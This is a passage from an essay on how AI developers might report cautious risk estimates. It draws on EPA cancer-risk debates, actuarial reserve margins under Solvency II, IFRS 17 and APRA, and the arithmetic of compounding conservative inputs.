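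The mean can exceed the 95th percentile in smooth distributions too. In an appendix, Finkel considers a lognormal curve with a standard error of a factor of 10, which gives the true value about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 10 of the median. The mean is then 14 times the median, not far below the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median. With a factor of 25, the mean is almost as high as the 95th percentile, and with a factor above about 27, the mean is higher.

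Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that means will be lower than upper-bound estimates. That is true if the upper bound is the worst plausible value, but not necessarily if it is a percentile. When a risk is very uncertain, its mean can exceed its 95th percentile, so a developer that switches from the percentile to an honest mean may have to report a higher number.

### Finkel's defence of caution

Finkel's proposal is mainly about choosing between rival scientific models. The EPA would default to the most cautious model that scientists consider plausible. Scientists would then describe the uncertainty in that model's inputs and let officials choose openly how cautious to be. The EPA would switch to a less cautious model only when scientists generally agreed that the default was no longer plausible.

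He argued first that the public wants this. If regulators overestimate a risk, society spends too much money on it, and if they underestimate it, people die who could have lived. Laws such as the Clean Air Act, which called for an "ample margin of safety", suggest that the public minds underestimation more. That may well be right, but the threshold and the ratio of c_u to c_o already express how much worse underestimation is. If scientists raise the estimate because underestimation is worse, and officials set a strict threshold for the same reason, together they count the preference twice.

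Finkel makes a stronger point when he warns that so-called best estimates are often medians or modes, not means. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, he cites a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes where the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about one home in five exceeded that. He also points out that nobody can calculate the mean without first studying the cautious end of the range, because the mean depends so heavily on it. But these points support using the mean, as Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed. They count against that proposal only if analysts claim to use the mean but report something lower.

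He also doubted that officials could add a sensible margin afterwards. Two risks can have the same median even though the 95th percentile is three times the median for one and a hundred times the median for the other. An official who multiplies both medians by ten goes well past the 95th percentile for the first risk but reaches only a tenth of it for the second. Finkel called the results of such generic safety factors "haphazard". A company that chose its margin under the EU's Code of Practice without describing its uncertainty would have the same problem. The official can avoid it by looking at the distributions, so the argument shows that scientists must report the spread, not that they should pad the estimate.

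McClellan and North accepted cautious defaults but objected to making caution the test for replacing them. They thought this would demand too much of new evidence and discourage research. In their example, formaldehyde, the upper bound on the cancer risk at one concentration fell almost fiftyfold, from 1.6 in 100 to 3.3 in 10,000, as scientists replaced default assumptions with measurements from rats and then monkeys. Finkel thought that cautious defaults encourage research, since scientists already put more effort into theories that would lower the estimates. The formaldehyde case does not settle this, because scientists collected those measurements while the EPA's defaults were cautious. An AI developer has an even stronger interest in evidence that its model is safe, so a cautious default might give it a good reason to produce some.

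The two appendices are closer on what to report. Both reject giving officials only an average when one theory implies almost no risk and another implies an unacceptable one. In the example with 97% and 3%, the average of 3 in 10,000 is a risk neither theory predicts. It is still the right figure for an immediate decision on release, but an official who saw only that figure would not know that a study to decide between the theories could show whether the risk is acceptable.

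### Can anyone separate the science from the policy?

The law professor Howard Latin attacked the separation of the estimate from the decision in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988). He noted that estimates submitted to one US agency for the risk from saccharin, an artificial sweetener, differed by more than a factor of a million. With a gap that wide, whoever picks the estimate has largely decided whether to regulate before any official has weighed the costs. Choosing a middle option is also a policy choice. When an EPA scientist defended one of the agency's rules for counting tumours as "middle-of-the-road", Latin replied that the agency had never explained why a middle position was a good one on a question of safety.

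Policy choices built into an estimate can also make it less cautious. In 1982 a senior EPA official, John Todhunter, concluded that formaldehyde posed too low a cancer risk to need regulation under the main law on toxic substances. He assumed, among other things, that low doses were safe and that vulnerable people would protect themselves because high exposures cause irritation. The EPA reopened the question after he left, and in 1984 it decided to regulate two categories of sources. Latin worried that courts and legislators find it harder to challenge a decision like Todhunter's when it is presented as a scientific finding rather than a policy.

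Later reports have largely accepted this point but kept the separation. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), expert reports since 1983 have insisted on a conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risk, though the first of them already recognised that choosing default assumptions takes a policy choice as well as science. Latin also wanted to keep the distinction and would add no policy bias where the science is reliable.

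His practical argument is that officials take the number and ignore the caveats. He quotes Peter Preuss, a government scientist, who worried that "all of the qualifications get lost and we focus on that number". The coverage of Anthropic's August rating suggests that this still happens. But padded numbers have the same problem, because an official who ignores caveats will also miss the one explaining that the estimate is deliberately high, and will think the risk is greater than it is.

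Latin also wanted scientists to be more cautious in some cases, such as when millions of people would be exposed, a substance is new, or safer substitutes exist. The release rule can account for most of this without inflating the risk estimate. Wider exposure increases the harm H. A short track record widens the distribution, which usually raises the mean. A good substitute reduces the benefit B and so lowers the threshold. If scientists raised the risk estimate because of the substitute, as Latin suggested, the same chemical would appear more dangerous whenever a competitor introduced a safer one.

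The hardest part of his challenge is about choosing the probabilities. In the example with two theories, somebody has to decide that the bad one has a 3% chance of being right. At 0.3%, the mean would have been about a tenth as high and would have met the threshold of 1 in 10,000. There may be no data to decide between the two figures, and a developer that wants to release its model has an interest in the lower one. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that at several critical steps there was no objective way to judge such probabilities. They proposed asking several experts, and described the full expected-value approach as a goal for long-range reform.

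A regulator could partly answer this objection by setting a minimum probability for the bad case in advance and letting developers go below it only with strong evidence. This minimum would be the kind of cautious default Finkel wanted. It would also be an explicit margin, because readers could replace it with their own probability and recalculate the mean.

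## How do actuaries set, disclose and release margins?

Insurers collect premiums now and pay claims later, sometimes decades later, so they have to estimate what they will owe and set money aside as a reserve. Actuaries long guarded against bad estimates by choosing cautious assumptions and reporting a single total. European, Australian and international rules now require an unbiased estimate and a separate margin for caution, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted for cancer risks.

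### Why insurers hold three layers of money

Suppose an insurer expects to pay claims of 100 million, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15 million. The claims then have about a two-in-three chance of falling between 85 million and 115 million. If the insurer holds only the best estimate of 100 million, it has a 50% chance of running short.

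It therefore adds a margin and capital. The margin covers claims somewhat worse than expected and compensates whoever carries the uncertainty. Capital covers rare disasters. EU insurers must hold enough capital to get through all but the worst year in 200, which in this example means total assets of about 139. Customers pay for the best estimate and the margin through their premiums, while shareholders put up the capital and keep whatever is left after claims.

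*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) explained to British actuaries how to convert their existing reserves for Solvency II, the EU's insurance regime since 2016. They had to remove every margin for prudence and then add a risk margin as a separate item. Explicit margins were fairly easy to remove, but implicit ones were harder to find because actuaries had built them into their judgements. The paper advised insurers to justify the size of any margins they removed.

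The actuaries also had to add "events not in data", their term for severe events missing from the insurer's records, because a best estimate is a mean and has to include them. The old reserves covered only what was reasonably foreseeable, so they could be padded in one place and too low in another. AI risk models that leave out routes to harm nobody has thought of can have the same problem.

### Margins on single assumptions

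The Canadian Actuarial Standards Board's *Standards of Practice* (2020) defines terms for caution in the inputs to a calculation. "Best estimate" means "without bias". A margin for adverse deviations is the difference between the assumption an actuary uses and the best-estimate assumption. The provision for adverse deviations is the resulting difference in the calculation's output.

For example, an insurer expects 10 claims of $100,000 each, or $1 million in total. To be cautious, its actuary adds a 10% margin to each assumption, which makes 11 claims of $110,000 each, or $1.21 million. The provision is the difference between the cautious and best-estimate totals, in this case $210,000, or 21% of the best estimate. American actuaries have argued for years about whether margins belong on each assumption or on the total.

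An AI developer could likewise make an implicit margin explicit by running its model twice, with and without the conservative assumption. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, for example, entering a 90% chance instead of 50% for the uncertain step raises the estimated risk by 80%, if the risk is proportional to that chance.

Manulife, a large Canadian life insurer, published the split in its 2022 annual report:

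| C$ billion, at the end of the year | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 275.6 | 255.9 |
| Provision for insurance risks (deaths and illness) | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| Provision for customers' behaviour, such as cancelling policies | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Provision for expenses | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Provision for investment risks other than credit | 34.4 | 33.9 |
| Provision for credit risks | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Provision for guarantees on investment funds | 1.7 | 0.7 |
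| Total provision | 64.4 | 58.9 |
| Best estimate plus provision | 339.9 | 314.8 |

Anyone who thinks Manulife was too cautious about investments can remove that line and keep the rest. The table also helps to explain why the provision shrank by C$5.4 billion in a year. The provision stayed at about 23% of the best estimate, so Manulife had not become noticeably less cautious. It attributed most of the fall to higher interest rates and its yearly review of methods and assumptions. A reader who saw only the two totals could not have told a change in caution from a change in the estimate, and Anthropic's August rating has the same problem.

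Manulife could set its margin for interest rates either by testing a few scenarios and using the worst result, or by testing many and averaging the results above a chosen percentile. Such an average includes very bad outcomes that the percentile alone can miss. For the earlier risk that is 1 in a million with 97% probability and 1 in 100 with 3% probability, the average of the worst 5% of cases is about 6 in 1,000.

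Canadian insurers no longer report provisions in this form. In January 2023 they moved to IFRS 17, the international accounting standard for insurance, which replaced IFRS 4.

### A confidence level

Australian general insurers, which cover things like homes and cars, set the margin on the total. Their regulator, APRA, requires a reserve with a 75% chance of being enough. The rule is now in a standard called GPS 340, which took over the valuation rules of the older GPS 320. In the example the reserve is

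100 + 0.674 × 15 ≈ 110

because 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. The margin is therefore about 10. Actuaries apply it once, and it widens automatically when they become less certain.

However, the 75th percentile of a very lopsided distribution can be lower than the mean, which would make the margin negative. APRA prevents this by requiring a margin of at least half a standard deviation. In the case with 97% and 3%, the 75th percentile alone would give 1 in a million, far below the mean of 3 in 10,000. With APRA's minimum, the figure would be about 1.2 in 1,000. An AI regulator that wanted a percentile rule for rare catastrophes would need a similar minimum.

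### The cost of holding capital

Solvency II sets the margin by asking what another insurer would charge to take over the obligations. That insurer would have to hold capital against them until the last claim was paid, and its investors would want a return for putting the capital at risk. The margin is the total of those returns:

margin = rate × sum over all years of [capital required in year t / (1 + r)^(t+1)]

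Here t counts years from zero, and r is the risk-free interest rate for the period, so the division converts later costs to today's money. The cost-of-capital rate is the return investors want above the risk-free rate, and the original rules fixed it at 6% a year.

In the example, capital of 38.6 brings the best estimate of 100 up to the 99.5% level. This is a simplification, because Solvency II measures the capital needed for one year's surprises. If the requirement runs off evenly over four years, the insurer needs capital of 38.6, 29.0, 19.3 and 9.7 in successive years, a total of 96.6. Without discounting, the margin is 6% of that total, or 5.8.

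Under Solvency II the insurer would hold this margin on top of the capital, for a total of about 144 instead of 139. The margin is there to pay another insurer to take over the policies if a terrible year uses up the capital.

Hidden caution does more damage in this system because the capital and the margin depend on the estimate. Dreksler and colleagues warned of a "double whammy" in which a wrong reserve also makes the capital wrong. If the actuary raises the estimate from 100 to 110 without disclosing it, and the capital and margin scale in proportion, the total rises by 14.4 rather than 10.

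British life insurers complained that the risk margin was too large and too sensitive to interest rates. Their combined margin rose from £30 billion to £44 billion between December 2015 and September 2016. After Brexit, the UK government cut the cost-of-capital rate used to calculate the margin to 4% from 31 December 2023, according to the PRA's *Solvency II review considerations for year end 2023*. LCP's *Solvency UK is born* estimated that the cut would lower margins across the industry by about 30%. In the example, the margin falls from 5.8 to 3.9.

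The current British formula is in HM Treasury's *Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) (Amendment and Miscellaneous Provisions) Regulations 2024* (2024), which replaced the inherited EU articles on 31 December 2024. For long-term business such as life insurance, but not for general insurance, it multiplies the capital for each later year by a further 0.9, until the combined multiplier reaches a minimum of 0.25.

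The EU is following more slowly. A 2025 directive lowers the rate to 4.75%, which reduces the margin by about 21%. A regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/269* (2026), adds a taper of at least 3.5% a year, which can remove at most half of the capital counted for any year. The European Commission added the taper because the old formula may count some risks twice, including deaths and cancellations. For example, a customer who cancels this year cannot cancel again next year. EU insurers calculate the margin the old way until 30 January 2027, when the regulation starts, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update*. EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on valuation of technical provisions* (2026) gives the same start date for the revised guidelines.

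The differences are large for distant risks. Before discounting, 100 of capital needed 20 years from now adds 6 to the margin under the original rules, will add about 2.4 under the new EU rules, and adds 1 for a British life insurer. These differences don't reflect a disagreement about how many people will die or when. The Commission wrote that it wanted to remove "unjustified layers of prudence" so that insurers could invest more in the European economy.

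An explicit margin is easier to lobby against. The industry knew exactly what it cost and campaigned to have it cut. But everyone else could also see the size of the cut, and it did not require changing the best estimates. If the caution had been built into the assumptions about deaths and cancellations, the same political pressure would have been on actuaries to change their view of the facts.

### One scale for different methods

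IFRS 17 calls the margin a risk adjustment and defines it as the compensation the insurer requires for bearing uncertainty from non-financial risks about the amount and timing of claims. The insurer chooses how to calculate the adjustment, but must keep it separate from the estimate and must not also build the same caution into its assumptions. The adjustment should be larger for rare but severe risks, and where the insurer knows little about the current level or trend of claims. It should shrink as experience reduces the uncertainty.

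Whatever method the insurer uses, it must also disclose the confidence level to which the result corresponds. This makes it possible to compare margins that insurers calculated in quite different ways. For the insurer in the example, without discounting, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Margin | Reserve | Chance that the reserve is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 0 | 100 | 50% |
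| Cost of capital at 4% (UK general insurance) | 3.9 | 103.9 | 60% |
| Cost of capital at 4.75% with taper (EU from 2027) | 4.4 | 104.4 | 62% |
| Cost of capital at 6% (original Solvency II) | 5.8 | 105.8 | 65% |
| Australian 75% rule | 10.1 | 110.1 | 75% |

A confidence level gives only the chance that a reserve will fall short, so two reserves at the same level can lead to very different losses when they do. IFRS 17 also does not specify whether the level refers to the next year or to the whole life of the policies. Even so, a company would tell readers much more by writing that it had raised its rating from a 50% to a 75% confidence level than by writing "an abundance of caution".

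### Releasing the margin

A margin belongs to a particular uncertainty and should disappear with it. With the original 6% rate, the margin in the example runs down like this:

| Year | Capital needed at the start | Margin at the start | Margin released during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If claims cost what the insurer expected, the released margin becomes profit. Shareholders earn it gradually, in proportion to the risk they carried each year. Under the Australian method, the actuary instead recalculates the 75% level at each valuation, and the margin shrinks as claims settle and the remaining uncertainty falls.

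If the insurer learns after a year that the remaining claims will cost 10 more than it thought, it should raise the best estimate by 10 and report the loss. It could hide the loss by using up the margin instead, but then the margin would be too small for the remaining uncertainty. IFRS 17 accounts make this harder because they show margin released for expired risk separately from changes in the estimates.

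### What American standards require

American accounting has gone furthest towards using a best estimate with no margin. Under the older rules, life insurers had to keep using many of the assumptions they made when they sold a policy, and those assumptions included a provision in case things went worse than expected. A 2018 accounting update required insurers to review their assumptions periodically and removed the provision from the main liability for future benefits. These changes make sense together, since an insurer that can correct an estimate later needs less room for error. By the same reasoning, an AI developer needs a larger margin when it publishes a model's weights than when it can still withdraw the model.

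The Actuarial Standards Board's *U.S. GAAP for Long-Duration Life, Annuity, and Health Products* (2022), which replaced a 2011 edition, covers cases where accounting rules still require a provision. It sets no percentage, but actuaries have to consider how uncertain each assumption is, how much past experience has fluctuated, and whether the insurer can reduce its risk, for example by changing premiums. They may add little or nothing to assumptions that hardly matter. They may set provisions one assumption at a time, but the provisions have to be appropriate in total.

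A provision also has to increase the liability. Assuming that customers will die sooner does this for life insurance but has the opposite effect for pensions. If actuaries cannot work out whether a provision would raise or lower the liability, the Actuarial Standards Board lets them leave it out. The direction can also be unclear in AI risk models. Assuming that attackers are highly skilled raises the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, but skilled attackers also need the model's help less, so the assumption could lower the estimate of the risk that the model adds.

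The most useful rules for AI are in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Health Insurance Assets and Liabilities*. The current version took effect in October 2024 and replaced one from 2011. Actuaries working for state regulators had complained that the memoranda supporting these opinions were inconsistent. The actuary must now state the amount of any explicit provision and whether the figures include "some level of implicit conservatism". The actuary must then judge whether the total caution, explicit and implicit, suits the purpose of the opinion, and disclose that judgement. The actuary may conclude that the figures should include no caution.

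The EU's Code of Practice for AI is weaker on this point, because a company could describe its stated margin in full but leave out the pessimistic inputs in its risk model.

For some health insurers, the actuary has to certify that reserves are "good and sufficient", meaning that they would cover the insurer's obligations under moderately adverse conditions. The Actuarial Standards Board defines these as unfavourable but not extreme events with a reasonable probability of occurring. The definition gives no number, so two competent actuaries could reach different margins, but they would at least be applying the same definition, unlike two AI companies that each choose an "appropriate" margin. An actuary who cannot reach a conclusion because of poor data has to issue an inconclusive opinion.

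The appropriate size of the provision can also depend on the quality of the evidence. The Actuarial Standards Board's 2017 draft, *Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 42*, suggested varying the provision with the credibility of the data or the stability of the key assumptions. The draft also covered follow-up studies, in which actuaries compare earlier estimates with what happened and use the results in the next estimate. The 2024 standard requires actuaries to disclose the results of any such studies they used.

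### What carries over to AI, and what does not

A developer could adopt most of the reporting rules now. It could show the best estimate and the margin on separate lines, disclose which assumptions are cautious, and explain each year's change, as Manulife did. When it raises a rating because of uncertainty, it could also state what evidence would let it lower the rating again.

Insurance margins usually expire with time because policies end and claims settle, but the risk from an AI model does not fall just because time passes. After a year in use without a catastrophe, a model can still cause one, and it may be more dangerous than before if people have found new ways to misuse it. A year without a rare harm is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. The developer should therefore release the margin only when it learns more about the risk or withdraws the model.

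Calculating the margin is harder than reporting it. The insurer in the example can estimate a standard deviation of 15 because it has records of many similar claims. If the true figure were 30, its "75%" reserve of 110 would have only a 63% chance of being enough, and its assets of 139, meant to fall short once in 200 times, would fall short about once in 10. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate the spread, so a stated confidence level could give a false impression of precision.

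Even insurers struggle when the past is a poor guide, and their best estimates have sometimes proved far too low. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) explains that the new EU rules require insurers to guard against relying too heavily on past data about climate risks. The Commission worries that such data may make the best estimate too low. This problem may be worse for AI, because its capabilities change much faster than the climate does.

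Insurers also benefit from pooling. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim, expects to pay $10 million. About $12.6 million would be enough in all but 1 case in 200, so the insurer needs margin and capital of about 26% on top of the expected claims. An insurer with one of these policies expects to pay $1,000 but needs the full $100,000, 100 times as much, to be equally safe. A catastrophe caused by AI is more like the single policy. Adding 26% to its expected harm would do almost nothing to prepare for the event, and releasing more models does not spread the risk if the developer has made the same mistake about all of them.

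Insurers and AI developers differ most in what happens when an estimate is wrong. If claims come to 130, the insurer in the example pays its customers out of capital, and its owners bear the loss. No fund can compensate people killed in an AI-assisted attack. A developer can prepare by monitoring use and keeping the ability to shut a model down quickly, but these measures only help if somebody notices the problem in time.

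Insurers can use an estimate with no caution in it because they hold a margin and capital in addition, which limits what AI developers can take from their example. A developer that compared its best estimate directly with the most risk it considered tolerable would have neither protection, and an insurer that held only its best estimate would be short half the time. Without capital to absorb a mistake, a developer needs protection in place before release, either a threshold set well below the tolerable level or safeguards that would still hold if the true risk were several times the estimate.

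## How large is the total when every step is made cautious?

Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst enters twice the mean for each, the result is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the mean risk. Someone who reviews the inputs one at a time will see only that each is twice its mean.

The developer in the earlier four-factor example could overshoot by more than that. Each of its factors has a 95th percentile five times the median. If the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal curve, the developer could compare any of these figures with its threshold of 10 in 10,000 a year:

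| Figure | Yearly risk | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the four medians | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.8 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 95th percentile of the total | 25 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Product of the four 95th percentiles | 625 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

The mean passes, but the true 95th percentile fails by a factor of 2.5, and the stacked figure in the last row fails by a factor of more than 60. The stacked figure is 92 times the mean and 25 times the true 95th percentile, which a reader might mistake it for.

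### Where the stacked figure lands

The logarithm of a lognormal factor follows a normal curve. Call its standard deviation σ, and suppose that all n factors have the same σ. On the logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so the product of the 95th percentiles is 1.645nσ above the median of the total. But independent factors partly cancel, because one is often low when another is high, so the standard deviation of the total is only √n × σ. The distance of the stacked figure above the median, in standard deviations of the total, is therefore

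1.645nσ / (√n × σ) = 1.645√n

| Number of factors | Standard deviations above the median | Percentile of the total | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

Because σ cancels, the stacked figure falls at the same percentile however uncertain the factors are, but the size of the overshoot depends on that uncertainty. If each factor's 95th percentile is k times its median, the stacked figure exceeds the true 95th percentile by a factor of k^(n − √n). With four factors that is k², which is 25 when k is 5 and 1.44 when k is 1.2. So a stacked figure can be at the 99.95th percentile and still be less than 50% above the true 95th percentile.

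Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measured the total from cautious steps in two ways, by the percentile at which it falls and by its ratio to the true figure at the intended percentile. Cullen worked out the lognormal case and also applied both measures to five published simulations, finding that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, found that the effect depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile the analyst picks for each.

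The same arithmetic gives the inputs needed to reach a chosen percentile of the total. With four equally uncertain factors, the developer would get the true 95th percentile of the total by setting each factor at about its 79th percentile, or 2.2 times its median. That is much milder than what most people would consider cautious.

Real factors are seldom equally uncertain. In *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, EPA staff (2004) replied to critics with an example in which the concentration of a chemical varies a thousandfold while the other factors, such as the volume of air people breathe, vary by no more than about 25%. Suppose the thousandfold range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and each of three other factors has a 95th percentile 25% above its median. Multiplying all four 95th percentiles then gives about the 97th percentile of the product, which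 is less than twice its true 95th percentile. When one factor is far more uncertain than the others, most of the caution comes from the value chosen for that factor.

A lognormal curve also has no upper limit, whereas a share cannot exceed 100%. In the four-factor example, the share of attempts that the model materially helps has a median of 10%, and its curve puts almost 1% of the probability above 100%. Capping the three shares at 100% lowers the mean only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 in 10,000. The cap matters more for larger shares, because an analyst who doubles a share of 60% gets 120%, which is impossible.

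### When the factors move together

The formula assumes that the factors are independent. If the logarithms of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the stacked figure lies at

1.645 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

standard deviations above the median. When ρ is 1, the factors move together perfectly and this is 1.645 for any n. Only then does multiplying the 95th percentiles give the 95th percentile of the total.

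Some AI risk factors probably move together, at least in part. If a model is more capable than it appeared in tests, it will materially help with more attempts, and more of those will succeed. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, more requests will get through and more people may try. Other factors move in opposite directions. For example, more skilled attackers need less help from the model, so assuming the worst about both their skill and their need for help is even more extreme than the formula for independent factors implies.

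Suppose every pair of factors in the four-factor example has a correlation of 0.5. The stacked figure of 625 in 10,000 is then at about the 98th percentile, and the true 95th percentile rises from 25 to about 160 in 10,000. The mean also rises, from 6.6 to about 80 in 10,000 with the shares capped (120 without the cap). A developer that removes the cautious inputs but treats the factors as independent could therefore replace a figure that is far too high with one that is twelve times too low. Its "best estimate" would pass the threshold, although the correct mean is eight times that threshold.

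A developer that abandons stacking therefore has to estimate the correlations, and there will be little data for that. It can instead model the common cause directly. To do this, it calculates the risk once assuming its tests measured the model's abilities correctly and once assuming they missed a lot, then weights each result by the probability of its assumption.

### How much stacking added in US cancer assessments

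Most of the evidence on the size of the effect comes from US regulation of cancer risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the most striking example, in which experts in decision analysis estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, with just two options for each of three choices. They could use data from rats or mice, convert the dose to humans by body weight or surface area, and assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose or faster than the dose. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. With mouse data, the choice between weight and surface area accounts for a factor of about 13, so the other two choices together account for a factor of roughly 2,700.

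The EPA's standard procedure was to take the cautious option at each step, so its estimate was at the top of the range. The factor of 35,000 is the ratio between the estimates from the most and least cautious sets of assumptions. Nobody could tell which set was closest to the truth, so the EPA's estimate wasn't necessarily 35,000 times too high.

Benzene gives a better idea of actual error, because the EPA later revised one of the numbers itself. In the late 1970s it gave priority to regulating benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, based on emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones. Critics thought other numbers were also too high. An industry study that used local weather data for each plant concluded that the EPA's exposure estimates were more than 50% too high on average. Two EPA analysts thought the agency's estimate of how strongly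 benzene causes cancer was four times too high, and a physician working for the industry said ten times. If the critics were right about exposure and cancer potency, an assessment with all three errors would have been at least 5 × 1.5 × 4 = 30 times too high, or 75 times using the physician's figure.

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, later studied the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. They compared the EPA's stated goals with its instructions to analysts. The EPA wanted the cancer risk remaining after a clean-up to fall within an acceptable range, with no more than 5% to 10% of the exposed population facing a risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris argued that the methods and exposure figures specified in the agency's guidance compounded caution well beyond this. The percentiles here describe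 differences between people rather than lack of knowledge, but the arithmetic is the same. With three equally variable inputs set at their 95th percentiles, about 0.2% of people would face a risk above the goal, instead of the intended 5%.

Even a supporter of caution should accept this criticism. The EPA had openly decided how much protection it wanted, but its technical instructions produced a different amount that no official had chosen.

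Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the combined effect of cautious inputs across 141 Superfund sites by replacing the EPA's values for three of them (the concentration of contaminants, how long people are exposed, and how much they swallow) with means. The cautious values gave estimated risks 27 times higher than the means did. With means, more than 40% of the sites where the EPA's rules required a clean-up would have moved into the range where it was optional.

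Tripling each of three inputs gives a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). In the invented AI example, a 95th percentile is five times the median and about 3.1 times the mean, so setting any three factors at their 95th percentiles would give about 30. The spread in that example is therefore not unusually wide by the standards of real assessments. Viscusi and colleagues changed only three inputs, and they thought adjusting other cautious ones might increase the effect.

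The comparison uses two sets of inputs to the EPA's method. If the method omits a way people are exposed, the estimate from mean inputs will be too low.

### Assumptions that were not cautious

Finkel used that possibility to defend the EPA in 1989. He accepted that the product of five numbers, each with a 5% chance of being too low, has a much smaller chance of being too low. But he denied that every standard assumption was cautious. Assessments commonly ignored indirect exposure, such as from chemicals that evaporate from hot water during a shower. They also treated all humans as equally susceptible to cancer, like inbred laboratory rodents. Recent studies had shown that models of how pollutants spread often underestimated concentrations, especially over complex terrain.

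He also pointed out that researchers had data on cancer in both animals and people for about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride. One group found that, on average, cautious extrapolation from the animal data agreed fairly well with human cancer rates. This is better evidence than a count of cautious steps because it compares the estimates with actual cancer rates in people.

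But the check covers only how strongly a substance causes cancer at a known exposure, whereas the three inputs that Viscusi and colleagues changed all concern exposure. Researchers also had good human data mainly for substances that had already caused noticeable harm, and extrapolation may be more accurate for those than for a chemical that turns out to be harmless. Finkel himself warned that two dozen substances were a limited basis for generalising, and that the human figures might be too low because they came from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

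In the appendix he later wrote for the National Academies, Finkel objected to the whole idea of stacking on mathematical grounds. If each factor is so uncertain that its 95th percentile is below its mean, then multiplying 95th percentiles gives a result below the mean, and each further step makes it less cautious. He is right, but for lognormal factors this happens only when the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median. With the fivefold spread in the AI example, replacing a mean with a cautious input roughly triples the result each time.

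A factor with a few extreme values can meet the condition more easily. One example is the earlier risk, which was 1 in a million with 97% probability and 1 in 100 with 3%. An AI factor might look like this if the model almost certainly doesn't help attackers but has a small chance of helping them a lot. The 95th percentile of such a factor isn't a cautious input.

In its 2004 paper, the EPA concluded that its mixture of high and average inputs gave reasonable results overall, but conceded that it could not say how high in the plausible range those results were without a detailed study of the uncertainty. That concession is more damaging than the factor of 27. Omissions may well have offset some of the stacked caution, but nobody had matched one to the other, so any balance was luck and would have differed from chemical to chemical. AI risk models also combine pessimistic inputs with missing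 routes to harm.

### Adding margins instead of multiplying them

Stacking cautious estimates exaggerates the total less when an analyst adds risks than when they multiply factors. The EPA paper cites a 1997 analysis by Cogliano of sites where people face several carcinogens at once. Adding the upper bounds for the individual chemicals gave a total about two to five times the central estimate. Similarly, a developer would exaggerate the total less by adding cautious estimates of the risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons and sabotage than by multiplying cautious inputs within each risk.

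American life insurers and their regulators have argued for more than a decade about this milder kind of stacking in VM-20, the life insurance chapter of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) manual for setting reserves. VM-20 sets some assumptions. For the others, the insurer's actuaries start from a best estimate and add a margin to each assumption separately.

*Aggregate Margin for VM-20 Proposal* (2013), by an American Academy of Actuaries task force, gives the example of an insurer with separate margins for deaths and interest rates, each covering a 1-in-200 event. If the insurer adds the two margins, the reserve covers something much rarer than 1 in 200, unless both events tend to happen together. For two independent, normally distributed risks of equal size, the combined margin covers about a 1-in-7,400 event. A margin covering a 1-in-200 combined loss would be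 29% smaller.

The task force also complained that actuaries took a long time to set the margins and often had to rely on judgement, particularly about how customers would behave, and that margins could cancel themselves out. Many insurers can cut customers' dividends or raise charges when experience is bad. If the calculation assumes bad experience as a margin and also assumes that the insurer responds in this way, the margin may have little or no effect on the reserve. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if it assumed unusually heavy misuse and also assumed that it would tighten its safeguards in response.

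The task force then listed the margins in VM-20, including the implicit ones. Some examples are:

| Part of the calculation | Where the caution is | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates | Prescribed percentage increases, and no allowance for people living longer in future | Use expected death rates |
| Income from investment funds | A cap on the income an insurer may count | Use expected income |
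| Interest rates, single-scenario method | A scenario with shocks of one standard deviation for 20 years | Use the scenario without shocks |
| Investment returns, many-scenario method | The average of the worst 30% of outcomes | Use the average of all outcomes |

The last of these can be large. For the insurer in the earlier example, with expected claims of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the average of the worst 30% of outcomes is about 117. That rule alone, applied to all of the insurer's uncertainty, would add more than the whole margin under Australia's 75% standard. An actuary who then added a separate margin for each assumption would count some of the caution twice.

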